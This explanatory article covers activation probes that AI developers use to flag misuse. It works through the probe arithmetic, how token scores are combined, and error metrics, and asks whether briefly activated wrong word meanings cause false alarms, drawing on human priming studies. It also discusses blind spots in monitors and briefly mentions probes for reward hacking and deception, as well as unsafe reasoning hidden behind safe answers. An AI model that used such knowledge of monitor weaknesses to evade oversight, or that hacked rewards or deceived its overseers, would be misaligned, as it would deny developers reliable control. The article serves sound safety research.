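# Briefly activated wrong meanings and false alarms in activation-based safety monitors

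## How an activation monitor turns a model's internal state into an alarm

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, turns text into long lists of numbers, computes with them, and turns the result back into text. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to the activity of neurons in a brain, since they encode what the model is processing and are hard to read. An activation monitor reads these numbers while the model runs and raises an alarm when they indicate something dangerous, such as a request for help with a weapon. Anthropic and Google use such monitors against misuse.

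Many words that suggest danger also have harmless meanings. In a computing question, "kill" means to stop a program, and a "virus" may be a piece of software. If a model's activations carry the dangerous meaning for a moment, before the rest of the sentence rules it out, a monitor that checks every moment could raise an alarm over an innocent question. Psychologists have long studied such short-lived meanings in people. Whether they occur in language models and set off monitors depends partly on how the model and the monitor work.

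### Tokens, layers and the causal mask

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. It looks up each token's vector, an ordered list of numbers (several thousand in a large model), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built the monitor in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers.

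Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from other positions in the text, so that the vector at "process" can come to reflect the word "child" before it. The second, a small neural network known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running sum that results is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, layer ℓ computes at each position:

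u = h(ℓ−1) + attention output

h(ℓ) = u + MLP output

A monitor can read the attention output, the MLP output or the residual stream. McKenzie and colleagues read the residual stream, which at any layer holds the sum of everything earlier layers have added. From here on, "an activation" means the vector for one token at one layer.

In models that generate text, a rule called the causal mask lets a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones. In the question "How do I kill a child process in Linux?", which is about stopping a program that another program has started, the activations at "kill" therefore can't reflect the words after it. If the preceding text is the same, they are identical at every layer whether the question is about killing a process, a wasp or a neighbour. The model does not revise them when it reads "Linux". Anything the model computes about the technical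 meaning goes into the activations at "process", at "Linux" and at the tokens that follow.

### The linear probe

The part of the monitor that reads activations is usually a probe, a small classifier that detects one property. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, credit the linear version to Alain and Bengio, who introduced it in 2016. It computes a single number from an activation h:

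z = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds the results. With a toy activation of three numbers, h = (0.5, 2.0, −1.0), weights w = (1.0, 1.5, 0.5) and b = −2.0, the score is z = 0.5 + 3.0 − 0.5 − 2.0 = 1.0. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the score to a number between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of 1.0 becomes 0.73.

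One layer is enough for a probe, but it can also use several. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) joins the activations from all of the model's layers into one vector and applies the same formula to it.

Nobody sets the weights by hand. Developers collect texts with labels, y = 1 for harmful and y = 0 for harmless, run them through the model, and let an optimiser adjust w and b until the probabilities p fit the labels as well as possible. The usual measure of misfit is binary cross-entropy:

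L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A probability of 0.73 gives a loss of 0.31 if the text is harmful and 1.31 if it is harmless. For a single activation h, the optimiser changes the weights w in proportion to −(p − y)h, where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text. Training therefore moves w away from the activations of harmless examples that scored high and towards those of harmful examples that scored low. The language model's own weights don't change.

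What a probe learns thus depends heavily on its training examples. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about building biological weapons and half harmless. McKenzie and colleagues wanted a probe for "high-stakes" conversations, where a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. They had GPT-4o write the training texts and found that its first attempts relied too much on particular words. They changed the procedure and removed texts whose labels a classifier could predict from such words just by counting them. Otherwise the probe might have done well in training by learning little more than which words went with which label.

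Each training label also applies to a whole text, while a probe that runs during a conversation has to score each token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe a problem with giving every token the label of its exchange. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless words and only one later turns harmful. The opening then has label 1 in one exchange and label 0 in the other, so ordinary training pushes the probe's score for it towards 0.5. Their remedy gives most of the weight in training to the tokens with the highest scores, so that the probe can rate the opening as harmless without penalty.

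### One harmless question, token by token

Suppose a monitor has a probe for violent requests, and each word of the Linux question is one token. The scores below are invented, but a real monitor would do the same arithmetic.

| Token | Score z | Probability σ(z) |
|---|---|---|
| How | −6.0 | 0.00 |
| do | −6.0 | 0.00 |
| I | −5.0 | 0.01 |
| kill | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| a | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| child | 2.0 | 0.88 |
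| process | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| in | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| Linux | −5.0 | 0.01 |
| ? | −5.0 | 0.01 |

The peak falls on "child", where the text so far reads "How do I kill a child". One token later the score drops.

To turn the ten token scores into a decision, the monitor needs an aggregation rule, which combines them into one score, and a threshold, above which it raises the alarm. The mean of the scores is −2.85, a probability of about 0.05, while the maximum is 2.0, a probability of 0.88. Moving averages, which many monitors use, lie between these two values. With a threshold of 0.5, a monitor that uses the maximum raises a false alarm and one that uses the mean does not, even though both have the same probe and the same activations. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would prevent the false alarm, but the monitor that uses the maximum would then miss any harmful request that peaked at 0.85.

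The developer decides what happens after an alarm. In Kramár and colleagues' set-up, a score above the threshold can trigger a protective measure in place of the model's normal answer.

### Counting the errors

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases on which the monitor raises an alarm. If 1,000 harmless cases produce 12 alarms, the rate is 1.2 per cent. The true positive rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor catches. Both rates are needed to judge a monitor, since one that raises an alarm on every case catches all the harmful ones but has a false positive rate of 100 per cent.

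Researchers therefore often fix the false positive rate and report the true positive rate. They sort the 1,000 harmless questions by score and place the threshold so that exactly ten lie above it, which gives a false positive rate of 1 per cent. If 86 of 200 harmful requests also lie above that threshold, the true positive rate is 43 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues report that rate for their best probe. The best full language model they tried as a monitor reached 55 per cent.

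The most common summary figure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose three harmful texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful text scores higher in ten of the twelve harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give about 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

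A monitor can have a high AUROC and still raise false alarms on harmless questions that contain words like "kill". Suppose that, out of 1,000 harmless questions, ten contain such a word and score above every harmful request, while the other 990 score below all of them. The AUROC is 0.99. Yet a developer who will tolerate only five false alarms in 1,000 must put the threshold among those ten questions, and the monitor then catches no harmful requests. Real cases are less stark, but the probe that caught 43 per cent had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development data, which McKenzie and colleagues used to choose between designs. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues consider ordinary AUROC unreliable for this purpose at low false positive rates, so they use a version that gives those rates more weight by covering the range from 0.1 to 10 per cent on a logarithmic scale.

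Live traffic is unlabeled, so companies can't measure the false positive rate on it directly. They instead report a flag rate, the share of all traffic on which the system acts. The flag rate is close to the false positive rate only if harmful requests are very rare and few of the flags are correct.

### Why developers use probes, and where they run

Probes are attractive mainly because they add little computation. The model has to compute its activations anyway to answer, and the probe adds one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe reading 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate model of four billion parameters, small by current standards, takes about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. According to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, using Claude 3.5 Haiku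 as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised running costs by about a quarter. Their probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the size of the guarded model, with almost no extra computation.

Another reason to monitor activations is that a model's text may not reveal what it is doing. Writing about Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes methods that inspect activations more urgent.

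Anthropic uses a linear probe to screen every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misuse related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5 per cent of traffic in a December 2025 trial, to a larger classifier, and a refusal depends on both results. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced further probes, for cyberattacks, with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. They warned that blocking traffic in real time would create friction for legitimate security research.

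Google runs misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues carried out the experiments behind them, which concern cyberattacks, on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read one layer from the middle of the model. False alarms are hard to avoid in this domain because harmful prompts closely resemble requests from people who defend computer systems, and somewhat resemble everyday programming questions. The problem persists with newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the cyber classifiers on Fable 5.1 will continue to block some harmless uses. However, not all classifiers are probes, so this does not show how many of the errors come from reading activations.

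Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one such tool by training one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the more information the description must have carried. They used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. A monitor based on such a tool needs a further step to judge the description before it can raise an alarm.

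### One concept, or harmful requests as a whole

Probes also differ in what their labels mean. Some target a single concept or behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes for reward hacking, which is when a model earns its reward by cheating at the task, and other researchers have built probes for deception. The labels for the weapons probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead record whether an exchange as a whole contains harmful content that the model should refuse.

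Whether a probe has made a mistake depends on what it was built to detect. Suppose that a probe for the concept of killing fires at the fourth token of the Linux question. If the activation there does represent causing death, the probe is correct, and the mistake is treating the concept as proof of a dangerous request. A probe for harmful requests that fires on the same question is wrong, because the question is harmless. Its developers can correct it by adding harmless questions about killing processes to the training data, and Kramár and colleagues do train on "hard negatives", harmless prompts that are difficult to tell from attacks.

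Such examples are of limited help at the word "kill" itself. Because of the causal mask, the activation at "kill" in "How do I kill" is the same whether the question goes on to mention a Linux process or a person, so the monitor gives it the same score in both cases, whatever its weights. Training can at best make that score reflect how often the opening led to harm in the training data. A middling score at "kill" may therefore mean that the violent meaning was briefly active, or only that the word often appeared in texts labeled harmful.

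## What counts as a transient spurious activation

A high score at "kill" in the Linux question points to a transient spurious activation only if the activations briefly represent the dangerous concept, here causing a death, and that concept is not part of the meaning that the whole text supports.

Whether an activated meaning is spurious depends on the text. If a model still represented the question as being about murder at the question mark, the violent meaning would be spurious but not transient. The definition doesn't involve alarms. Such activations could come and go without triggering any monitor, and monitors also raise false alarms for other reasons.

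### Brief over layers, brief over tokens

In experiments on people, "briefly" means a fraction of a second. A model has no comparable clock, but a concept's activation can appear and fade across the layers at one token or from one token to the next.

In "My laptop has a virus", the model starts with the same vector for "virus" as in a medical text, and attention then adds information from "laptop". Suppose a probe could read the disease meaning at layers 1 to 12 but not from layer 13 on. The disease meaning would then be transient across layers, and the model would have resolved the ambiguity before it reached the next token.

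In "How do I kill a child process in Linux?", no word before "kill" suggests a nonviolent meaning. A probe may therefore be able to detect the violent meaning at "kill" in every layer, including the last, and stop detecting it only at "process", so that meaning lasts for only a few tokens.

A monitor that reads only layer 40 would not detect a meaning that had faded by layer 13, but it could detect one that lasts through every layer at "kill", as could a monitor at any other layer. Attention can also draw on the activations at "kill" for the rest of the text. Researchers have to look at the later tokens to find out whether the model has dropped the meaning.

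### Puns, irony and intended double meanings

The writer of a pun intends two meanings to stay active. *The Effect of Salience on Chinese Pun Comprehension* (Zheng, Wang and Wang, 2020) contrasts puns with temporary ambiguity and describes an experiment by Coulson and Severens, who recorded brain responses to sentences such as "During branding, cowboys have sore calves". Half a second after the pun, both meanings of "calves" were available in both halves of the brain. A listener who dropped either meaning would miss the joke, so neither is spurious. Similarly, if a programmer jokes about going to prison for killing child processes, the violent meaning is part of the joke, so its activation isn't spurious. An alarm would still be false, because the joke is harmless.

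Models may not classify such cases the way people do. *Pun Unintended* (2025) reports that language models' accuracy at detecting puns dropped by 50 per cent on sentences subtly altered to mimic puns. A model that wrongly detects a pun could keep a spurious meaning to the end.

Irony is harder to classify, since the speaker doesn't intend the literal meaning of the words. Giora and Fein (1999), in *Irony*, had 48 students read short stories in Hebrew. In one, a boy has just eaten pizza, falafel, ice cream and half a cake, and his mother tells him, "I think you should eat something." The students then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was a word. After 150 milliseconds they were faster with words that fitted the literal meaning of such remarks, like "little", than with words that fitted the ironic one, like "stop". After a full second they were equally fast with both, so the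 literal meaning was still active when the ironic one had caught up.

Giora and Gur (2003), in *Irony in conversation*, explain this by arguing that a listener needs the literal meaning to notice how far it is from the facts. On their account, an unsuitable meaning fades if the listener has no such need for it. They also report that the literal meaning of "What a lovely day for a picnic" was still active two seconds after an ironic use, but had faded by then when the day really was sunny. Fading alone therefore doesn't show that a meaning was wrong. The definition treats a meaning that helps to build the final reading as part of that reading.

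Giora and Gur cite an experiment by Williams on the word "firm". The meaning "solid" stayed active when people read about a teacher who was not firm, but "strict" did not stay active when they read about a firm bed. Strictness builds on the idea of solidity, but not vice versa. The computing senses of "kill" and "virus", the standard examples, derive from the older senses in much the same way, so readers of a Linux manual may keep some of the older meaning in mind. If models do likewise, part of the violent meaning could persist to the end of the question, and a false alarm would not be due to a transient activation. Words with unrelated meanings, such as "bank", make a cleaner test.

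A writer can also use an innocent meaning as cover. Someone who asks how to get a bug into a neighbour's bedroom, while talking only about insects, may want to plant a microphone. The listening-device meaning might appear in the activations for only a token or two, but an alarm would be correct. A rule that ignored every short peak would miss this request. The same words could also come from a child planning a prank with a beetle. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) treats the correct label for a request as depending on its text, the intention behind it and the context of use. A probe has access to the intention and context only as far as the text reveals them.

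### Other causes of false alarms

Four other causes can produce a high score on harmless text. They differ from a transient spurious activation in whether the model represents the dangerous concept at all and whether that concept is part of the final reading.

| Cause | Example | Dangerous concept represented? | Part of the final reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient spurious activation | "How do I kill a child process in Linux?" | Yes, briefly | No |
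| Dangerous topic in legitimate use | A virologist asks how a virus enters lung cells | Yes, throughout | Yes |
| Word form | A probe responds to the word "kill" itself, whatever it means | No | No |
| Rejected option | A reasoning model considers explaining how to start a car without its key, then advises calling a locksmith | Yes, for part of the reasoning | Yes, as something rejected |
| Noise | A misspelt question about baking salmon produces one odd, high-scoring token | No | No |

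Waiting for more context doesn't prevent the false alarm in the virologist's case, because the virus is still the subject at the end. The error is treating the topic as evidence of harm. With thresholds set on a broad mix of requests, Schwarz's probes blocked between 69 and 99 per cent of harmless requests that shared a topic with harmful ones.

In the rejected-option case, the model interprets the words correctly, although the case looks most like a transient spurious activation because the dangerous concept appears and then drops out. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and the sentence about starting the car means what it seems to mean. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) tracked a probe's estimate of how likely the final answer was to be harmful in seven such models. When the answer turned out safe, the average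 estimate fell clearly as the model went from reading the prompt to reasoning about it. Considering and rejecting a harmful answer would produce that pattern, but an averaged curve can't show that the models did this. Whether an alarm here is false also depends on what the developer wants to catch. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for harmful reasoning, warns that safe-looking answers can mask unsafe reasoning, which some developers will want to know about.

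Noise can also look like a briefly activated meaning. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues scored tokens individually, the probability changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. A change of that size at "kill" is therefore weak evidence that a meaning has appeared or disappeared.

### Word form and meaning

Word form is the hardest of these causes to rule out, because it raises the score at the same word where a wrong meaning would. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) measured how much of a model's response to a word depends on the word itself and how much on its meaning. They compared neurons, the individual numbers inside each layer's MLP, across pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design.

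| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (lender) twice | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
| **Different word** | "bank" and "lender" | two unrelated words |

The study used 407 ambiguous words and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Each pair was either the same word used with two different meanings or two different words with the same meaning. For each pair, the study computed the cosine similarity of the neurons' values at the two words, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In all nine models, the values were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In Llama-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for different words.

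To compare layers, they divided this gap by the full range:

R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

When R is above zero, sharing a word matters more than sharing a meaning. In GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, R fell from 0.74 at the first layer to 0.29 at the last. R stayed above zero at every layer of every model tested.

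Missing context may explain part of this overlap. The sentences are ordinary prose, so the words that settle the meaning must sometimes come after the ambiguous word, where the causal mask keeps the model from using them. Missing context can't explain all of the overlap, because the bidirectional models BERT and ELECTRA show the same order.

Ait Hou and Hwa found the same problem in sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding concepts in activations. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder therefore rewrites an activation x as a sum of many directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, give the standard form:

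x ≈ x₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Here x₀ is a constant vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f, which is never negative, is that feature's strength for this activation. An encoder computes the strengths by multiplying x by a matrix of weights, adding constants and setting negative results to zero. By default, Minegishi and colleagues use 32 times as many features as the activation has numbers. Training adjusts the weights and directions to minimise

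L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The second penalises active features, and the constant λ sets how heavily. Nothing in the formula refers to meaning, so researchers have to check whether a feature stands for a single concept. Minegishi and colleagues did so with pairs such as the "space" that astronauts walk in and the "space" between someone's teeth. The strongest feature differed between the two meanings more often in deeper layers.

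In autoencoders for two small models, Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18 to 36 per cent of the features active at ambiguous words responded about equally to both meanings. Quadrupling the number of features made little difference. One GPT-2 feature did not distinguish between the meanings of 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". Its automatically generated label concerned adjectives and adverbs for sound or scale. Ait Hou and Hwa take it to encode word form, but it fired on 47.5 per cent of all inputs, so it is also a poor detector of any particular word. A feature labelled "killing" could therefore be active in the Linux question without the violent meaning being present.

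A better test would be to train a probe on violent texts that never contain the word "kill". If the probe still scored high at "kill" in a computing question, the form of the word could not be the reason. There is some evidence that probes detect more than vocabulary. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), a linear probe for harmful prompts had an AUROC 0.06 higher than a classifier based on word counts, but only 0.015 higher than one based on sentence embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a whole sentence. These comparisons cover whole prompts, so they don't show what a probe responds to at one word.

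### Readable concepts and used concepts

Even a probe that responds to meaning shows only that the activations contain the information. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that the model never uses again. A discarded meaning of "kill" could be such a leftover.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested how far a probe and a model rely on the same information. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to answer true-or-false questions wrongly, and applied an existing probe for truth at layer 20. Because an activation is roughly a sum of features, so is the probe's score. Apart from a constant,

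w·x ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + f_M(w·d_M)

They ranked the features twice, once by the size of w·d, which is how strongly the probe responds to each, and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common. Removing features from both lists flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. In the one model and task tested, the features the probe weighted most were mostly not the ones that most affected the answer.

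*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations for the objects influenced the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the last layers, probes read the count easily, but the activations no longer influenced the answer.

A monitor reacts the same way to a leftover meaning as to one the model acts on. The definition therefore requires only that a probe can detect the concept and that the word's form doesn't explain the probe's result.

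### The argument for concern

The case for expecting false alarms from this source has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Models briefly represent meanings that the text does not support.
2. They do so along the direction that the monitor reads.
3. The aggregation rule and the threshold let a short signal through.
4. Monitors therefore raise false alarms on harmless text.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold for the same texts, but the false alarms may be too rare to matter. Suppose that 5 per cent of harmless questions briefly evoke a dangerous meaning, that the probe responds to half of these, and that 2 per cent of those responses pass the threshold. This would produce five false alarms per 10,000 harmless questions.

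Premise 1 would be false if "kill" in computing texts scored no higher than "stop" on a probe trained without either word. This would have to hold at every layer, wherever the clarifying words appeared, and for other ambiguous words too.

Premise 2 is a claim about the probe's weights, w. If the activation at "kill" is h = h₀ + a·c, where c is the direction of the violent meaning and a is its strength, then the meaning adds a(w·c) to the score. If w·c is zero, the probe doesn't respond to the meaning, however strong it is. A developer could test this by removing a·c and recomputing the score. If the score stayed high, something else would be causing it, perhaps the word form. But a probe for violent requests will rarely have a w·c of zero, because genuine requests for violence contain the same concept.

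Whether premise 3 holds depends on the monitor. If the monitor uses the maximum token score, one high-scoring token is enough to trigger it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead average the scores of the latest 16 tokens. If fifteen of them score −5, the sixteenth would have to exceed 75 to raise the mean above zero, so a short signal needs several fairly high-scoring tokens to trigger the monitor. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, nonetheless find that existing probes often rely on a few high-scoring tokens and raise false alarms when terms from weapons-related fields occur in harmless text. When they trained probes to require support from several stretches of text, the probes caught more harmful exchanges at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. This supports premise 3 but has little bearing on premise 1, since a biologist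 who names a pathogen usually means the pathogen. Developers could refute premise 3 for a particular monitor by replaying harmless conversations and finding that short peaks never push the combined score over the threshold.

They could also test the conclusion directly by sorting a monitor's false alarms by cause. If hardly any depended on a meaning that the rest of the text ruled out, transient spurious activations would be a minor problem for that monitor, even if all three premises were sometimes true.

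## Do people activate every meaning of an ambiguous word?

The idea that a wrong meaning can be briefly active comes from experiments on people. Asking people which meanings came to mind doesn't help much, because someone who hears that a doctor removed an organ doesn't notice thinking of a church instrument. From the 1970s on, psychologists therefore looked for ways to detect active meanings without relying on listeners' reports.

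### How cross-modal priming works

The main method, cross-modal priming, relies on the fact that people recognise a written word faster if a related word came just before it. For example, they recognise "dog" faster after "cat" than after "cloud". Swinney, Onifer and colleagues (1979), in *Semantic facilitation across sensory modalities in the processing of individual words*, found that hearing a word also speeds up decisions about related words on a screen.

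Onifer and Swinney (1981), in *Accessing lexical ambiguities during sentence comprehension*, describe a typical procedure:

1. A participant listens to a sentence over headphones and tries to understand it. The sentence contains an ambiguous word, such as "bug".
2. At a chosen moment, a signal on the tape that the participant can't hear makes a string of letters appear on a screen.
3. The participant presses one of two buttons to indicate whether the letters form a word. Psychologists call this task lexical decision. In other experiments, participants read the word aloud, and the clock stops when they start to speak.
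4. The written word relates to one meaning of the ambiguous word ("spider"), to the other ("spy") or to neither. The unrelated words serve as controls and match the related ones in length and frequency.

The measure of interest is the time saved:

priming = average time for control words − average time for related words

If people take 753 milliseconds to respond to the control words and 706 to respond to the related words, the priming is 47 milliseconds. Priming for "spy" after "bug" suggests that the listening-device meaning was active, whether or not the listener noticed it.

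Participants also have little reason to look for double meanings. In Onifer and Swinney's first experiment, 40 of the 56 sentences were fillers, and only four trials paired an ambiguous word with a written word related to its intended meaning. In *Automatic Access of the Meanings of Ambiguous Words in Context* (1982), Seidenberg, Tanenhaus and colleagues interviewed participants after one such experiment and found that they hadn't noticed any ambiguous words.

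Experimenters can also test different moments by moving the signal on the tape. Earlier methods usually tested only one moment, and their results conflicted. In 1974 Conrad had people name the colour a word was printed in, which takes longer when the word's meaning is already active. Right after an ambiguous word, both of its meanings caused a delay, whatever the sentence was about. Oden and Spira waited half a second and found a much larger delay for the meaning that fitted the sentence. Seidenberg and colleagues think both results were right and that the activation of the meanings had changed during that half second.

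Another early task, phoneme monitoring, led to a similar dispute. Listeners press a button when they hear a word that starts with a given sound, and in several studies they were slower just after an ambiguous word. Swinney and Hakes found in 1976 that a strong context removed this delay, and they concluded that listeners had activated only one meaning. Cairns and Hsu (1980), in *Effects of prior context on lexical access during sentence comprehension*, got the same result but argued that the conclusion didn't follow, because listeners may have activated both meanings and dropped one before they pressed the button.

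### Spiders, roaches and other bugs

In 1979, David Swinney tested whether people activate every meaning of an ambiguous word. Lucas, in *Lexical Access During Sentence Comprehension*, gives the best-known example from the study. Participants heard that a man was not surprised to find "spiders, roaches, and other bugs" in the corner of his room. As the word "bugs" ended, one of three words appeared on the screen: "ant", which fits the insect meaning; "spy", which fits the listening device; or "sew", which fits neither.

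People recognised both "ant" and "spy" faster than "sew", so the listening-device meaning was active even though the sentence had just listed two kinds of vermin. When the written word appeared four syllables later, less than a second at normal speaking speed, people still recognised "ant" faster than "sew", but no longer "spy".

By the second test point, "spy" had lost its advantage. The sentence was therefore strong enough to settle the meaning, so a weak context doesn't explain why both meanings were active at the first test point. Swinney concluded that hearing a word automatically activates all its meanings and that context then selects among them, a view known as exhaustive access. On the rival view, selective access, a strong enough context keeps the unwanted meaning from becoming active at all.

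In the same year, Tanenhaus, Leiman and Seidenberg reported a similar pattern for grammar. Their participants heard sentences such as "John began to tire" or "John lost the tire" and then read a word aloud. After "began to", only a verb makes sense. When the word appeared right at the end of "tire", people were faster with both "sleep" and "wheel", whichever sentence they had heard. When it appeared 200 or 600 milliseconds later, they were faster only with the word that fitted the sentence. Grammar therefore had no visible effect until after the ambiguous word, even though it had completely ruled out one reading.

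### Dominant and subordinate meanings

Swinney's ambiguous words had two meanings of similar frequency, so his results had another possible explanation. Hogaboam and Perfetti had proposed in 1975 that people check meanings in order of frequency and stop at the first one that fits. If two meanings were about equally common, some people would start with one and some with the other, and those who started with the wrong one would go on to the second. The group average would then look as if everyone had activated both.

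The two theories make different predictions when a sentence supports the dominant meaning. A listener who checks meanings in order would stop at the dominant one and never reach the subordinate one. Onifer and Swinney tested this with words whose dominant meaning came to mind first for at least 75 per cent of people. Their first experiment, with 40 students and 16 ambiguous words, tested for priming only at the end of the word. The second, with 64 students and 48 new words, also tested for it 1.5 seconds later. The teaching page *Cross modal lexical decision* gives two of the sentences, one about people using insecticide to kill a bug on the floor and one about the FBI putting a bug under a coffee table. The table shows the priming in milliseconds.

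| Sentence supports | Written word relates to | First experiment, end of word | Second experiment, end of word | Second experiment, 1.5 seconds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant meaning | Dominant meaning | 47 | 34 | 29 |
| Dominant meaning | Subordinate meaning | 99 | 34 | −3 |
| Subordinate meaning | Dominant meaning | 31 | 25 | −1 |
| Subordinate meaning | Subordinate meaning | 58 | 72 | 52 |

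At the end of the word, all the differences were statistically significant, including the crucial one in the second row. After 1.5 seconds, only the meanings that fitted the sentence still showed priming. These results are hard to explain if the search stops at the first suitable meaning.

The 99 milliseconds don't show that the rare meaning was more active than the common one, because Onifer and Swinney didn't match how closely the written words were related to the two meanings. "Spy" might be more closely related to one sense of "bug" than "spider" is to the other. It is fairer to compare sentences, averaging over both kinds of written word. In the first experiment, priming was 65 milliseconds for unsuitable meanings and 53 for suitable ones. In the second, it was 30 and 53. Unsuitable meanings were therefore active in both experiments, but only the second suggests that context had already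 weakened them.

Lucas examined strength more closely, using pairs such as "air" and "heir" that sound the same but are spelled differently. When the written word appeared 100 milliseconds after the spoken one ended, both meanings showed priming, and the dominant meaning showed more, whichever meaning the sentence supported. When the written word appeared at the start of the spoken one, only the meaning that fitted the sentence showed priming. The context had activated that meaning first, and the sound of the word then activated the other one despite the context.

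Another of Lucas's experiments used words with several meanings, such as "draft", in sentences that supported the most common one. But at the end of the word, neither the second nor the third most common meaning showed significant priming. Lucas suspected that the written words were too weakly related to those meanings. That may be right, but it still leaves little evidence that people activate meanings beyond the second most common.

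### Where one meaning wins at once

Seidenberg and colleagues ran five experiments to test whether the kind of context affects which meanings people activate. In the first, 48 students heard fragments like "If John buys the straw", which fit both meanings of "straw", and then read "hay" or "sip" aloud. To measure full priming, the experimenters also replaced "straw" with an unambiguous word, such as "wheat" before "hay".

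At the end of the word, "straw" produced 49 milliseconds of priming and the unambiguous words produced 45, so both meanings of "straw" seemed to be fully active. After 200 milliseconds, priming was 33 milliseconds for "straw" and 59 for the unambiguous words. If listeners had by then settled on one meaning, choosing each about equally often, "straw" would help on about half the trials. Average priming would then be about half of 59, or roughly 30 milliseconds, which is close to the 33 observed. People apparently chose a meaning within a fifth of a second, even though the sentence contained no clue to which one was intended.

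In the second experiment, "Although the farmer bought the straw" gave a different result. "Hay" showed priming immediately, but "sip" showed none at either delay. The remaining experiments investigated why this wording changed the result.

| Kind of word | Support for one meaning | Example | Active at the end of the word | Active 200 ms later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nouns | None | "If John buys the straw" | Both | One or the other |
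| Two nouns | General knowledge | "You should have played the spade" | Both | The one that fits |
| Two nouns | A closely related word | "The bridge player trumped the spade" | The one that fits | The one that fits |
| Noun and verb | Grammar | "They decided to watch" | Both | The one that fits |
| Noun and verb | Grammar and a related word | "The gardener cut the rose" | Both | The one that fits |

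Seidenberg and colleagues infer that knowledge of the world doesn't restrict which meanings become active, but a single related word can. For example, "bridge" passes some activation directly to the card sense of "spade" before the listener hears "spade". They suggest that words like "rose" are different because the noun and the verb have separate entries in memory. Each entry responds to the sound of the word, so activating one early doesn't suppress the other.

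The effects are small. In the bridge-player experiment, people were 14 milliseconds faster with words that fitted the intended meaning and 6 milliseconds slower with words that fitted the other one. The difference between the two meanings was statistically reliable across both participants and words in that experiment, but only across participants in the farmer experiment, so the bridge-player experiment is the better evidence.

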